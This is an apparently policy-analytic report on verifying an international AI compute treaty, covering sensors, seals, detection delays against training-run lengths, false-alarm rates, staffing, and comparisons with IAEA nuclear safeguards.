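A network tap copies some of the data that passes between machines. Baker and colleagues propose that taps record a random sample of this traffic, which a computer trusted by both sides would compare with the job the operator declared. This could give much more detail than power readings, since the sample may include the instructions and numbers that the chips send each other. A tap could help distinguish a declared run from a different one on the same chips.

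The fastest connections between AI chips are the most useful to tap, but also the hardest, because they use proprietary hardware, some of it in the same package as the chips. A complete tap would require manufacturers to redesign that hardware. Taps placed further out, such as between racks, would cover only part of the traffic. A tap is also useless on encrypted data unless the operator provides the key. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the methods for analysing their recordings as open research problems.

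The amount of network traffic can help show what a cluster is doing, even if nobody reads the contents. Chips training a model together have to exchange huge sets of parameter changes, while a group of chips answering text questions sends out only short streams of words. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest physically limiting the connections. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and a very slow link to everything else, so it could still serve users but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, though inspectors would have to check that the limits stayed in place.

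Cameras can show whether chips and instruments stay where inspectors left them, but not what the chips are calculating. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech plan, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. The interval between pictures has to be shorter than the time it takes to pull a server out of its rack. Data centres already have security cameras, but the operator controls them, so a treaty body would need its own, in housings that show signs of interference. Baker and colleagues treat cameras as a supplement to other methods, but cameras would still be among the first sensors a treaty body could use, because the technology is ordinary.

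### Making a reading trustworthy

Moving the instrument outside the chip isn't enough to make its readings reliable, because the operator has guards, technicians and a great deal of time alone with the equipment. The treaty body therefore needs to know that the instrument still works and that nobody has tampered with it or altered its data.

Sealing deals with the first risk. A tamper-proof enclosure is meant to keep intruders out, while a tamper-evident one only has to show that someone got in. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI hardware, as it is for nuclear inspections, because a state's laboratories can probably open any box eventually. Tamper-evident seals only work if someone checks them, and Baker and colleagues suggest regularly inspecting a random sample, as inspectors would do with the chips themselves. If a building has a single meter, inspectors could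 check its seal on every visit. The seal also has to cover the meter's connection to the cable, so that inspectors can tell if someone has moved the meter to a different circuit.

Digital signatures protect the data after it leaves the instrument. The instrument contains a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to calculate a short code from each batch of readings. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that instrument and that the readings are unchanged. Altering a single digit makes the check fail. A signature can't show that a reading was accurate, so the reliability of the data also depends on the seal around the sensor.

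An operator could still resend a genuine old recording. To prevent this, the treaty body can send the instrument a new random number, which the instrument must include in its next signed message. Rahman and Tajdari want this protection for on-chip counters, along with a signing key built into the hardware. They also require that the path from the counter to the monitoring program be protected against tampering, and that the chip check at startup whether the program is the approved version.

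Meeting those requirements inside an AI chip is difficult. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting computations and hardware keys. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate meter can be simple, built mainly for security, and replaced without touching the chips, which is a strong reason to prefer external instruments even though the counters are already in place.

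If a monitor sends a message only when it detects training, the treaty body cannot tell from its silence whether the cluster is complying or the monitor is broken. The monitor should therefore send a signed, numbered status message at fixed intervals, giving the time and the condition of its seal. A missing number would then be a reason to investigate.

A status message can't show that the detection program has stopped recognising training. To check that, inspectors can run a known training job and see whether the program flags it. Kimpson (2026) tried this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* with a deliberately misconfigured monitor. The monitor flagged 0.17 per cent of the known training, compared with 100 per cent for a working one.

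The state hosting the cluster has the opposite worry, that the instrument is spying on it or could sabotage its equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, watch the instruments being made, and take apart a random sample of the finished ones. They also want physical limits on what each instrument can send, which in many cases would mean no internet connection. An instrument with no connection can't provide a live feed, though it can save its readings to a sealed recorder.

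A live feed would need a compromise, such as a line that carries only short messages in an agreed format. If the instrument signs these messages without encrypting them, the host can read everything that leaves the building but can't change it undetected.

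## Detection time against the length of a training run

How much a delay of up to three months matters depends on how long a forbidden run lasts and how quickly anyone could act on an earlier warning.

### How long a run takes

The length of a run comes from a simple division:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × top speed of one chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that a job achieves. The specimen declaration's rate of 10^15 operations a second per H100 assumes 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. The table below applies that rate to the draft's two bans and to clusters of different sizes. The last column uses a much higher cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which a different treaty might set.

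| H100s | 10^23 FLOP (banned retraining) | 10^24 FLOP (banned new model) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (looser cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | 160 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days |

Real runs would often take longer than the table shows. At 25 per cent utilisation, all the times in the table double, and a developer would probably struggle to keep 100,000 chips busy on a job as small as 10^24 FLOP. But the treaty body should plan around the shorter times in the table, because a cheating operator has good reason to tune the job well.

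Developers usually train their largest models for about three months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. The list ends in July 2025 with LG's EXAONE 4.0, which took 133 days, so it doesn't cover the largest models of 2026. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects that growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs would reach that length around 2027, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2025 to 2029.

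These figures are a poor guide to how quickly someone could break a low cap. Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 350 times the draft's limit for new models. At its average pace, the run would have passed that limit after about six hours. Llama 3.1-405B would have passed it on the third day. Runs of similar size can also differ widely in length. ByteDance's MegaScale run used 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 21 days, while EXAONE 4.0 used less compute over 133 days.

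It can also be hard to say when a run starts and ends. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the run that produces a named model as the last step in a long process. Before it, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release.

Repeated reinforcement learning also makes it unclear when a run ends. Suppose a company gives an old model ten rounds of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every round needs approval under the draft and is below the 10^23 limit on retraining, but together they use five times that limit. The draft's definition of a training run has no rule for adding up successive rounds. On 1,000 chips, each round would take about 14 hours and all ten would take six days, but the company could spread them over half a year by leaving weeks between them. A treaty would need to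 specify whether the violation begins with the first round or with the one that takes the total over the limit.

### The delay with declarations

Suppose a state files a declaration every R days, and a prohibited run starts at a random moment between two filing dates. The wait until the next filing is equally likely to be anything from zero to R days, so it averages R/2, or about 46 days for quarterly reports. A run of length L, if L is shorter than R, finishes before the filing whenever the wait is longer than L. The probability of that is:

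1 − L/R

A 30-day run under quarterly reporting has a 67 per cent chance of finishing before the next report is due, and a 90-day run under annual reporting has a 75 per cent chance.

An operator who knows the filing dates has an advantage over one who starts at random, because a 30-day run started the day after a filing would be certain to finish before the next one. The treaty body could remove this advantage by asking for declarations on dates it doesn't announce.

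When the declaration arrives, the examiners still have to discover that it is false. Let q be the probability that one round of checks exposes the lie. If every round has the same chance, independent of the others, the examiners need 1/q rounds on average. The first round comes after an average of R/2 days and each later one adds R days:

mean delay = R/2 + (1/q − 1) × R

With quarterly reports and q = 0.3, the mean delay is 46 + 212 = 258 days, or about eight and a half months, excluding the time needed to process each return. The next table gives the results for other intervals, also excluding processing time.

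| Reporting interval | Chance that a 28-hour run finishes before the next filing | Same for a 12-day run | Same for a 58-day run | Mean delay if every check succeeds | Mean delay if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 99.7% | 97% | 84% | 183 days | 1,034 days |
| Quarter | 99% | 87% | 36% | 46 days | 258 days |
| Month | 96% | 60% | 0% | 15 days | 85 days |
| Week | 83% | 0% | 0% | 4 days | 20 days |

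The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured q for an AI cluster, but the formula still shows what would be worth improving. Doubling q to 0.6 would cut the mean delay under quarterly reporting from 258 days to 106. Halving the interval instead would cut it to 129 days, and might lower q if the same examiners had to check twice as many returns. A sealed recorder that inspectors collect every quarter could bring q close to 1 if its readings reliably reveal training. The mean delay would then be about 46 days, even though no data left the building between visits.

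Assuming that the checks are independent overstates how well declarations work. A run in the first quarter makes only that quarter's return false. To have another 30 per cent chance of catching the false return, examiners would have to reopen it in the summer with new evidence, such as testimony from someone who has since left the company. If they only repeat the same comparison, they will probably miss it again. In the worst case, examiners catch 30 per cent of false declarations at the first check and never catch the other 70 per cent.

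### The delay with a live feed

A live feed removes the wait for the filing date, but several steps remain between the start of a run and any response:

response time = sensor delay + comparison with declared runs + human judgement + political decision + travel and access

The sensor delay can be as short as a few seconds. Kimpson continuously monitored the supply current of a single H200 while bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, interrupted its ordinary inference. The median time from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The building-level detector takes longer because it needs five minutes of readings.

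An operator can lengthen the sensor delay by disguising the run. In building-level simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise was to vary the work in each round of training by extreme amounts. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs within a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same were true of a large run, training that normally takes 28 hours on 10,000 chips would take between 54 and 103 hours, which gives the treaty body more time.

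Checking an alarm against the treaty body's list of approved runs could take minutes if software can search the list. A person then has to judge whether the alarm is worth acting on, which takes longer if false alarms are common.

The next steps depend on the treaty's rules for access. The MIRI draft says that registered clusters must be open to physical inspection. As an example, it suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The 12 hours don't include the flight or the time it takes to decide to send a team.

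A challenge inspection has to wait for the executive council's decision, and the draft sets no deadline for it. The state then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, other states may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The officials might stop someone from carrying out a copy of the model on a disk, but they couldn't stop the operator from sending it over a network. The draft doesn't specify whether an alarm at a registered cluster would lead to an ordinary visit or a challenge inspection.

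Inspectors stationed permanently at a site would not need to travel to it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres and giving the inspectors physical access to the hardware.

The table below compares the three arrangements. The times for the comparison, the analyst's judgement, the flight, the council's decision and the walk to the machines are assumptions. The other times come from the draft or from the tests of the building-level detector.

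| Step | Inspectors already at the site | Team sent without a council vote | Challenge inspection after a request for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building meter raises an alarm | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Comparison with approved runs | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Analyst's judgement | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| State explains itself | None | None | Up to 5 days |
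| Council decides | None | None | 1 day |
| Travel and access | 10 minutes | 24 hours (12 in the air, 12 from the airport) | 24 hours |
| Total | 1.5 hours | 25 hours | 7 days |

In the slowest arrangement, the state's explanation and the council's decision take six of the seven days. Replacing the building meter with a probe that responds in three seconds would save less than five minutes. Even when a team can leave at once, travel takes 24 of the 25 hours, so the sensor's speed still matters little.

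One day for the council's decision is optimistic if the suspected state is the United States or China, because either could use its veto. A state can request a challenge inspection without first asking for clarification, which would cut the total to about two days.

Judging by these totals, how often a device needs to report depends on how long a response takes. If a response takes a week, daily reporting would add only half a day to the total on average. Reporting within minutes matters when someone is close enough to act within hours.

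### Which clusters each method can cover

The treaty body can stop a training run only if it responds before the run finishes. Because more chips mean a shorter run, each response time sets a maximum cluster size, above which the treaty body would respond too late. The table uses the response times above and the same speed per chip as before.

| Method | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
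|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly filing (up to 91 days) | 13 H100s | 130 | 64,000 |
| Live feed and challenge inspection (7 days) | 170 | 1,700 | 830,000 |
| Live feed and visiting team (25 hours) | 1,100 | 11,000 | 5.5 million |
| Live feed and inspectors at the site (1.5 hours) | 19,000 | 190,000 | More than 90 million |

Quarterly declarations work best with a high cap. With a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a run on any cluster of up to 64,000 H100s would span at least one filing date. Grok 3's training averaged the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s at the draft's assumed speed, which is within that range. But a filing during a run may not expose it. For the 58-day run on 100,000 chips, with q = 0.3, quarterly reports would have a 19 per cent chance of exposing the run before it finished. Monthly reports would raise that to about 50 per cent and weekly reports to about 95 per cent, if examiners could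 process each report immediately and weekly checks were as thorough as quarterly ones.

With the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a quarterly filing is sure to fall within a run only if the cluster has no more than about 130 chips. For the stricter limit on retraining old models, the cluster would need 13 chips or fewer, and the draft doesn't require clusters that small to be registered. An operator of any registered cluster could therefore complete a banned retraining between two quarterly reports.

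The same problem affects the quarterly register of chips. If a state secretly removed 500 H100s from a registered site the day after filing, it could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 23 days, well before the next register was due. Quarterly counts are enough to catch the removal of a few dozen chips before they could finish such a run, but larger removals call for cameras or seals that inspectors check more often.

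A live feed is most useful when a run would last longer than the response but not as long as the reporting interval. Under the 10^24 limit, a 12-day run on 1,000 chips is one example, because even the seven-day procedure would bring inspectors in before the run ended. On the specimen cluster of 10,000 chips, the run would finish almost six days before a challenge inspection could begin. A team that left without a council vote would arrive with less than three hours to spare, so one delayed flight would be enough to make it miss the run.

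On the largest clusters, only inspectors already at the site could respond fast enough to stop a 10^24 FLOP training run. With 100,000 chips, that run could finish in 2.8 hours and a banned retraining in 17 minutes. The inspectors would take 1.5 hours to respond, too late to stop the retraining.

### Approval in advance and slower clusters

When a run can finish before anyone responds, the treaty has to prevent it from starting or slow it down. The draft requires inspectors to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, but a cheating operator wouldn't ask for approval. The rule therefore needs some physical control over the cluster that prevents training from starting without approval.

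The simplest control is to switch the chips off, which the draft treats as a last resort, but this also stops permitted inference. The draft would also let the treaty body restrict the connections between chips, their calculation or memory speed, or the length of the numbers they use, any of which would make a run take longer. For example, if slow connections made training 100 times less efficient on the specimen cluster, a 28-hour run would take 117 days, and at least one quarterly filing would fall within it.

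Connection limits work only while training needs much more data traffic than inference. This could change, so the draft bans research on training methods that would work across scattered sites. The limits would also delay lawful training on the same cluster until inspectors removed them, so they are better suited to data centres that only run finished models.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, sets out three demanding criteria for slowing training on clusters reserved for inference, and its author would want verifiers to meet at least one. They could account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation or memory use, leaving little for anything else. They could wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a training run kept losing its progress. Or they could recompute the cluster's outputs closely enough that less than 0.01 per cent of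 the outgoing data could carry hidden messages, such as parameter updates for another machine. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these criteria.

Even a check that accounted for 95 per cent of the computation would leave room for some cheating. On the specimen cluster, the other 5 per cent is equivalent to 500 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days if the operator could use them efficiently. That is long enough for a live feed and a challenge inspection to detect the run before it finished, but not for quarterly reports to do so. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, 5 per cent of the capacity could complete the run in a little over two days.

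The draft also mentions mechanisms that would let the executive council switch off chips remotely. These would remove the travel time, but the council would still have to agree. In their notes on withdrawal from the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest a stronger version that is not in the draft. Chips would need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so any one of those countries could stop a cluster by withholding approval. No inspector would have to arrive before the run ended. But a government would have to let a rival switch off its data centres, including those doing lawful work.

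### Late detection and deterrence

The prospect of being caught may deter a state from starting a run, even if detection would come only after the run had finished. Suppose a state would gain B by cheating, would lose C if punished, and has a probability p of being caught and punished. On a simple calculation, cheating benefits the state only if B is greater than p × C. With quarterly checks and q = 0.3, the probability of exposure is 76 per cent after four checks and 94 per cent after eight. If exposure always led to punishment, a penalty a little more than 1.3 times the gain would deter a state that expected four checks. But if repeating the checks doesn't raise the probability of exposure, p stays at 30 per cent and the penalty would have to be more than 3.3 times the gain.

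Punishment deters violations only if it still matters by the time it comes. Wasil and colleagues want verification to be reliable and early, which they define as before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. Nuclear inspectors use a similar standard to decide how often to visit. For Scher and colleagues, the advantage is superintelligence. They expect it to cause extinction, which no later punishment could make up for, so they want to prevent even one violation that leads to it.

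However, a run can break the draft's limit without producing superintelligence. The drafters expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be safe with current algorithms, so the low limit leaves a margin. If a dangerous model needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the specimen cluster would have to run for 1.6 years. At least six quarterly filings would fall in that period, which gives an 88 per cent chance of exposure if q = 0.3 and the checks are independent. Detection can therefore be slower under a treaty with a low limit than under one with a limit just below the danger level.

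Nobody knows how large the margin is, and better algorithms would shrink it. A cheating state could also start from an existing model, which would save it most of the compute.

The work that precedes a final run helps the inspectors. Denain and Wu report, using evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that the final run accounts for a minority of a company's research computing. If so, a secret programme that followed the same path would have to hide more than twice the FLOP of its final run. It would also need staff for months, and any of them might talk. But a state that copied published methods could skip many of the experiments and keep each of the others below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no report.

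The likelihood of punishment depends on the country. The United States and China have little to fear from the council because they hold vetoes. But under Article XII of the draft, a state with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may act without the council's prior approval. The listed measures include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The council reviews these measures afterwards. States are supposed to try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, except in emergencies.

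Clusters in declared facilities are also easier to disable. Scher and colleagues argue that this adds another kind of deterrence, because a state may not bother to start a run that it expects others to stop. This kind of deterrence depends on fast detection, since nobody can interrupt a 28-hour run that they learn about in the next quarterly report.

Acting quickly also carries a risk. Scher and colleagues chose deadlines of hours and days for resolving disputes, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before using force. A live feed could make waiting harder, because a government that sees an alarm from a large cluster may believe it has only a few hours to act. It might then attack a data centre that was running only permitted work.

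## Data volume and false alarms at the treaty body

False alarms are expensive, and they are also dangerous if an alarm could lead a government to attack a data centre. The number of false alarms depends on what the sensors measure and where the readings are processed, because some sensors produce far more data than the treaty body's headquarters could handle.

### Data from a site of 100,000 chips

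The table compares four sources of data for one large site. The reading counts come from the laboratory tests and simulations described earlier, and the byte sizes are assumptions.

| Source | Assumptions | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly declaration | 50 bytes for each chip, plus 50,000 job entries of 100 bytes | 0.1 MB (10 MB a quarter) |
| One building power meter | 20 readings a second, 4 bytes each | 7 MB |
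| Counters inside the chips | 10 values a second for each chip, 4 bytes each | 350 GB |
| Current probe on every chip | 200,000 readings a second for each chip, 2 bytes each | 3.5 million GB (3.5 petabytes) |

A declaration would fit in an email. Building meters would also be easy to handle, since a thousand of them would send only 7 GB a day in total. Each chip would send ten values, made up of a time stamp and the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used. For the whole site, these add up to about 32 megabits a second, which a household broadband line could carry.

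The current probes each produce about 35 GB a day, and the whole site would need a constant connection of 320 gigabits a second. A quarter's recordings would fill about 15,500 hard disks of 20 terabytes. A treaty body could perhaps manage this for one site but not for hundreds, and it would gain little from the raw readings. Kimpson's detector reduces each five-second recording, about 2 MB, to 25 numbers that describe its pattern. At four bytes each, they take up 100 bytes, a 20,000th of the original.

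A computer at the site should therefore do this reduction. The treaty body could then choose what to receive:

| What leaves the site | Data per day for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 25 numbers for each chip every five seconds | 170 GB |
| One score for each chip every five seconds | 7 GB |
| One hash for each chip every hour | 77 MB |
| Alarms only | A few hundred bytes for each alarm |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file, here 32 bytes long. Any change to the file would give a different code, and nobody can work out the contents from the hash. Sending hashes as well as alarms lets the treaty body check whether the on-site computer has missed something, which it could not do with alarms alone. The operator keeps the raw recordings and the treaty body keeps the hashes. Inspectors can later pick an hour at random, ask for the recording, and confirm that it matches the hash before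 analysing it themselves. Keeping a week of recordings would take about 1,200 disks.

A working draft published online, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, proposes this arrangement for network taps. Only hashes leave the building, and an isolated computer on the premises examines random samples of the stored traffic. If the operator can't produce a recording, or the recording doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check. The same rule would suit current recordings. It would also let the treaty body reanalyse old recordings with a better detector, as long as the operator was still required to keep them.

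### From error rates to alarms

Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. The building-level detector that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute window. With 288 windows in a day, a single meter would raise about 2.9 false alarms a day, and a thousand meters would raise almost 2,900.

Running a detector on each chip multiplies the number of false alarms. At the 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's program, a site of 100,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce about 8.8 million flagged windows a day if each chip were checked in consecutive 30-second windows. The program estimates the probability that each window contains training, so a regulator could require a higher probability before flagging a window. The regulator would then get fewer false alarms but miss more training.

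Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows are flagged. In 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip, it raised one false alarm. If monitors on 100,000 chips raised false alarms at the same rate, the site would produce about 11,000 an hour.

That figure is very uncertain because the chip ran inference for only 29 minutes of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came while it was idle. Zero alarms in 29 minutes of inference is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour for the site. Treaty planners would need weeks of recordings from busy chips.

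Looking at more windows before deciding greatly reduces false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues tested one way to do this with the building meter. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run, and calculate the fraction, p, that score at least as high. Each window contributes a factor of 1/(2√p), and the test raises an alarm when the running product of these factors exceeds 1,000.

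An ordinary window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the product by 0.7. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies it by 35. Two such windows in a row multiply it by 1,250, so the test could catch an obvious training run in ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, it raised three false alarms. The product tends to shrink during permitted work, so someone would have to restart the test regularly, perhaps every day. Otherwise, a real run would have to reverse that decline before it could trigger an alarm. With a daily restart and the intended false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day, a meter would raise about one false alarm every 1,000 days, down from 2.9 a day.

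Disguised runs take longer to detect. Against one version of the varied-work disguise, the test flagged 68 per cent of runs within an hour, 95 per cent within three hours and all of them within six. Against a harder version, it flagged 44 per cent within an hour and 75 per cent within six hours, and still missed 13 per cent after a full day. It would probably never have flagged most of the missed runs, because their windows didn't increase the product on average.

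### Trading speed for fewer false alarms

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms since the 1950s, originally for problems such as spotting faults on a production line. The standard method is the cumulative sum test. For each reading, it takes the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading would be if training were under way than if it weren't. It adds these logarithms to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

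Raising the threshold by a fixed amount multiplies the average time between false alarms, but only adds to the delay. With a threshold of h, false alarms are on average at least e^h readings apart, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), and the delay is about h divided by the information in each reading. This gives a rule that the mathematician Gary Lorden proved, restated by Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*:

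mean delay in readings ≈ ln(mean number of readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading

The information per reading is the average of those logarithms during training. It is high when training looks very different from permitted work. The rule is accurate only when false alarms are rare, and it assumes successive readings are independent.

Suppose a sensor on each chip takes one reading a second, and training shifts the average reading by half a standard deviation. If the readings follow a bell curve, the information per reading is half the square of the shift in standard deviations, or 0.125. The table shows the rule's results for a site with 100,000 chips.

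| Average time between false alarms on one chip | False alarms at the site | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 hours | 11,000 an hour | 83 seconds |
| 30 days | 3,300 a day | 118 seconds |
| 1 year | 270 a day | 138 seconds |
| 100,000 years | 1 a year | 230 seconds |

Cutting the site's false alarms from 11,000 an hour to one a year adds less than two and a half minutes to the delay. That is small compared with the hours it takes to respond to a live feed, so a treaty body has little reason to accept a high false-alarm rate to save time.

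The rule takes much longer to detect a faint change. A shift ten times smaller carries a hundredth of the information, so the average delay before an alarm rises from 230 seconds to 6.4 hours. An operator could produce a faint change by mixing a little training into a lot of inference, but the training would then take longer. If the shift shrinks in proportion to training's share of the work, an operator who devoted 10 per cent of the site's computing to a run of 10^24 FLOP would need 28 hours, and the alarm would come after 6.4 hours on average. At 1 per cent, the run would take 12 days and the alarm would take 27 on average, so the operator would usually finish first.

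Software could cut the 27 days to under six hours by adding up the evidence from groups of 100 chips, which would provide up to 100 times as much information each second. This works only if the operator spreads the training evenly across the group and the chips' random variations are independent.

Publishing the allowed false-alarm rate also helps an adversary delay detection. Ramtin and colleagues analyse an adversary who knows that rate and makes the change just faint enough to exploit it. The detection delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, instead of with its logarithm, which makes the detector almost useless. A treaty would probably have to publish the rate, because states would want to know how often to expect inspectors. The main defence is to make faint training too slow to be worth doing, which is easier on small clusters than on a site of 100,000 chips.

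### Combining, ranking and closing alarms

One chip raising an alarm means very little, because a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP at the rate used for the specimen cluster. Software at the site should therefore alert headquarters only when many chips raise alarms together.

The software could divide the site into 100 groups of 1,000 chips and send an alert when 15 chips in one group start an alarm within the same minute. If each chip raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, a group would average about two a minute. If those alarms were independent, 15 in one minute would happen by chance about once in ten years across the whole site. A cheating operator could train on only 14 chips in every group to stay under the threshold. Those 1,400 chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about eight days, so the software would also need to count how many chips across the site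 stay in alarm.

False alarms would often share a cause. Kimpson's monitor learns from recordings of permitted work and flags everything unlike them. When the recordings left out prompt processing, the monitor flagged all of it. When they left out idle time, it raised alarms for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. An exploratory version of the check that used recordings from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of inference on other days. If a company introduced a new service without telling the inspectors, thousands of chips could raise alarms at once. The software should group these into one case with one explanation.

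The treaty body's staff would then rank the cases. The detector's score doesn't help with this, because hidden training, undisguised training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 in Kimpson's tests. A better measure is how soon the flagged chips could break a limit, which puts a case with 10,000 chips far above one with 100. A second detector could also help. A classifier that Kimpson had fitted to examples of training raised no alarm during undeclared non-AI work, while the main monitor raised one almost throughout. A case should move up the list if both detectors raise an alarm.

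Software could close many cases by matching the chips and times to an approved training run. For the others, the operator would have to identify the job and show its records. Inspectors could rerun the job with the probe attached and compare the recordings. If they suspect tampering, the cameras that Baker and colleagues propose could show whether anyone touched the probe.

Some cases will still be unresolved. As the hash proposal points out, monitoring won't deter a state that can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but an agreement that treats each malfunction as a violation would soon collapse. It recommends that the parties test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that always end by attributing the anomaly to error or malice. Such an attribution would be hard to guarantee, because a state might refuse to take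 the last step.

### Gaps in the feed

Equipment fails, so the treaty body needs a rule for missing data. If only the data connection is down, the site's recorder can send its readings later, but a sensor that fails leaves a permanent gap.

When records are missing, the treaty body could sensibly assume that the chips were training at full speed throughout the gap, unless other evidence shows otherwise. The response then depends on the size of the gap. A failed probe on one chip can wait for the next routine visit, because one chip would need more than three years to complete even a banned retraining. If the feed from all 100,000 chips stops, they could complete that retraining in 17 minutes, so the treaty body should call the site at once and ask the operator to stop the chips until the sensors work again.

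Small gaps in the probes' records add up, as unexplained hours in a declaration do. To keep the missing hours below what one banned retraining needs, the probes would have to record 99.987 per cent of the site's 216 million chip-hours in a quarter. However, an operator can't easily assemble a large run from scattered gaps, because training needs many connected chips at the same time. The treaty body should therefore add up only gaps that occur at the same time on chips that could work together.

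A second, independent sensor would make the rule less burdensome. If some of the probes were down but a building meter kept recording and showed no sign of training, the missing probe data would matter less. But the meter's readings would be weak evidence about a small group of chips, and the operator could still claim that both had failed. The treaty could therefore set a quota for each site, with extra inspections for operators whose equipment fails more often than similar equipment elsewhere.

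### How many people

The staffing estimates here assume 1,000 registered sites and 1,600 working hours a year per employee. They also assume that an analyst needs an hour to deal with an alarm and two working days to check a declaration.

| Task | Hours a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Check 4,000 quarterly declarations | 64,000 | 40 |
| Judge alarms from building meters, at 1 per cent for each five-minute window | 1.05 million | 660 |
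| Judge alarms from building meters, with the day-long test | 365 | 11, to keep two people on duty at all times |

The day-long test produces about one alarm a day across all 1,000 sites. The treaty body would still need a desk staffed day and night, because leaving warnings until Monday would defeat the purpose of a live feed. If alarms were not combined, a single site of 100,000 chips would need about 62,000 analysts to handle the alarms from its probes.

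A live feed would need fewer desk staff than the declarations, but more of its work would take place at the sites. If 1 per cent of the probes at the large site failed each year, technicians would have to replace about three a day, and someone would have to seal each new one. Inspectors would have to supervise a recording of every new kind of permitted work, because an operator who secretly trained a model during the recording could teach the monitor to accept training. Kimpson's results suggest spreading each set of recordings over several days. If a company changes its models every few weeks, this could keep inspectors at the site almost permanently. A building meter would need much less maintenance.

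The treaty body would also need many more staff to test declarations properly. Inspectors would need about 23,000 random picks from the log each quarter for a 95 per cent chance of hitting one banned retraining among the 216 million chip-hours at the large site. Checking those picks at 15 minutes each would occupy 15 people full-time at that site alone. Forty examiners are enough to read the declarations from 1,000 sites, but they could investigate only a small fraction of the claims in them.

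## Declarations and remote monitoring in nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, through checks called safeguards. Since the 1970s, it has received far more reports than its inspectors can test. In 2023, according to an IAEA fact sheet, the agency's 848 safeguards staff covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations. Inspectors carried out 3,136 verifications in the field, an average of 2.3 per location. Between visits, the agency relies on states' reports and on instruments that inspectors leave behind, so its record is the longest available test of how reports and instruments work together.

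### Accounts, declarations and visits

The first layer of nuclear safeguards is bookkeeping. The operator of a nuclear plant records every receipt, shipment and change in its material. The state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. About once a year the operator also counts its whole stock, and the state sends the IAEA the result. Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's books, count and weigh items, and measure some of them with radiation detectors. They also take samples for laboratory analysis, including 565 of nuclear material in 2023.

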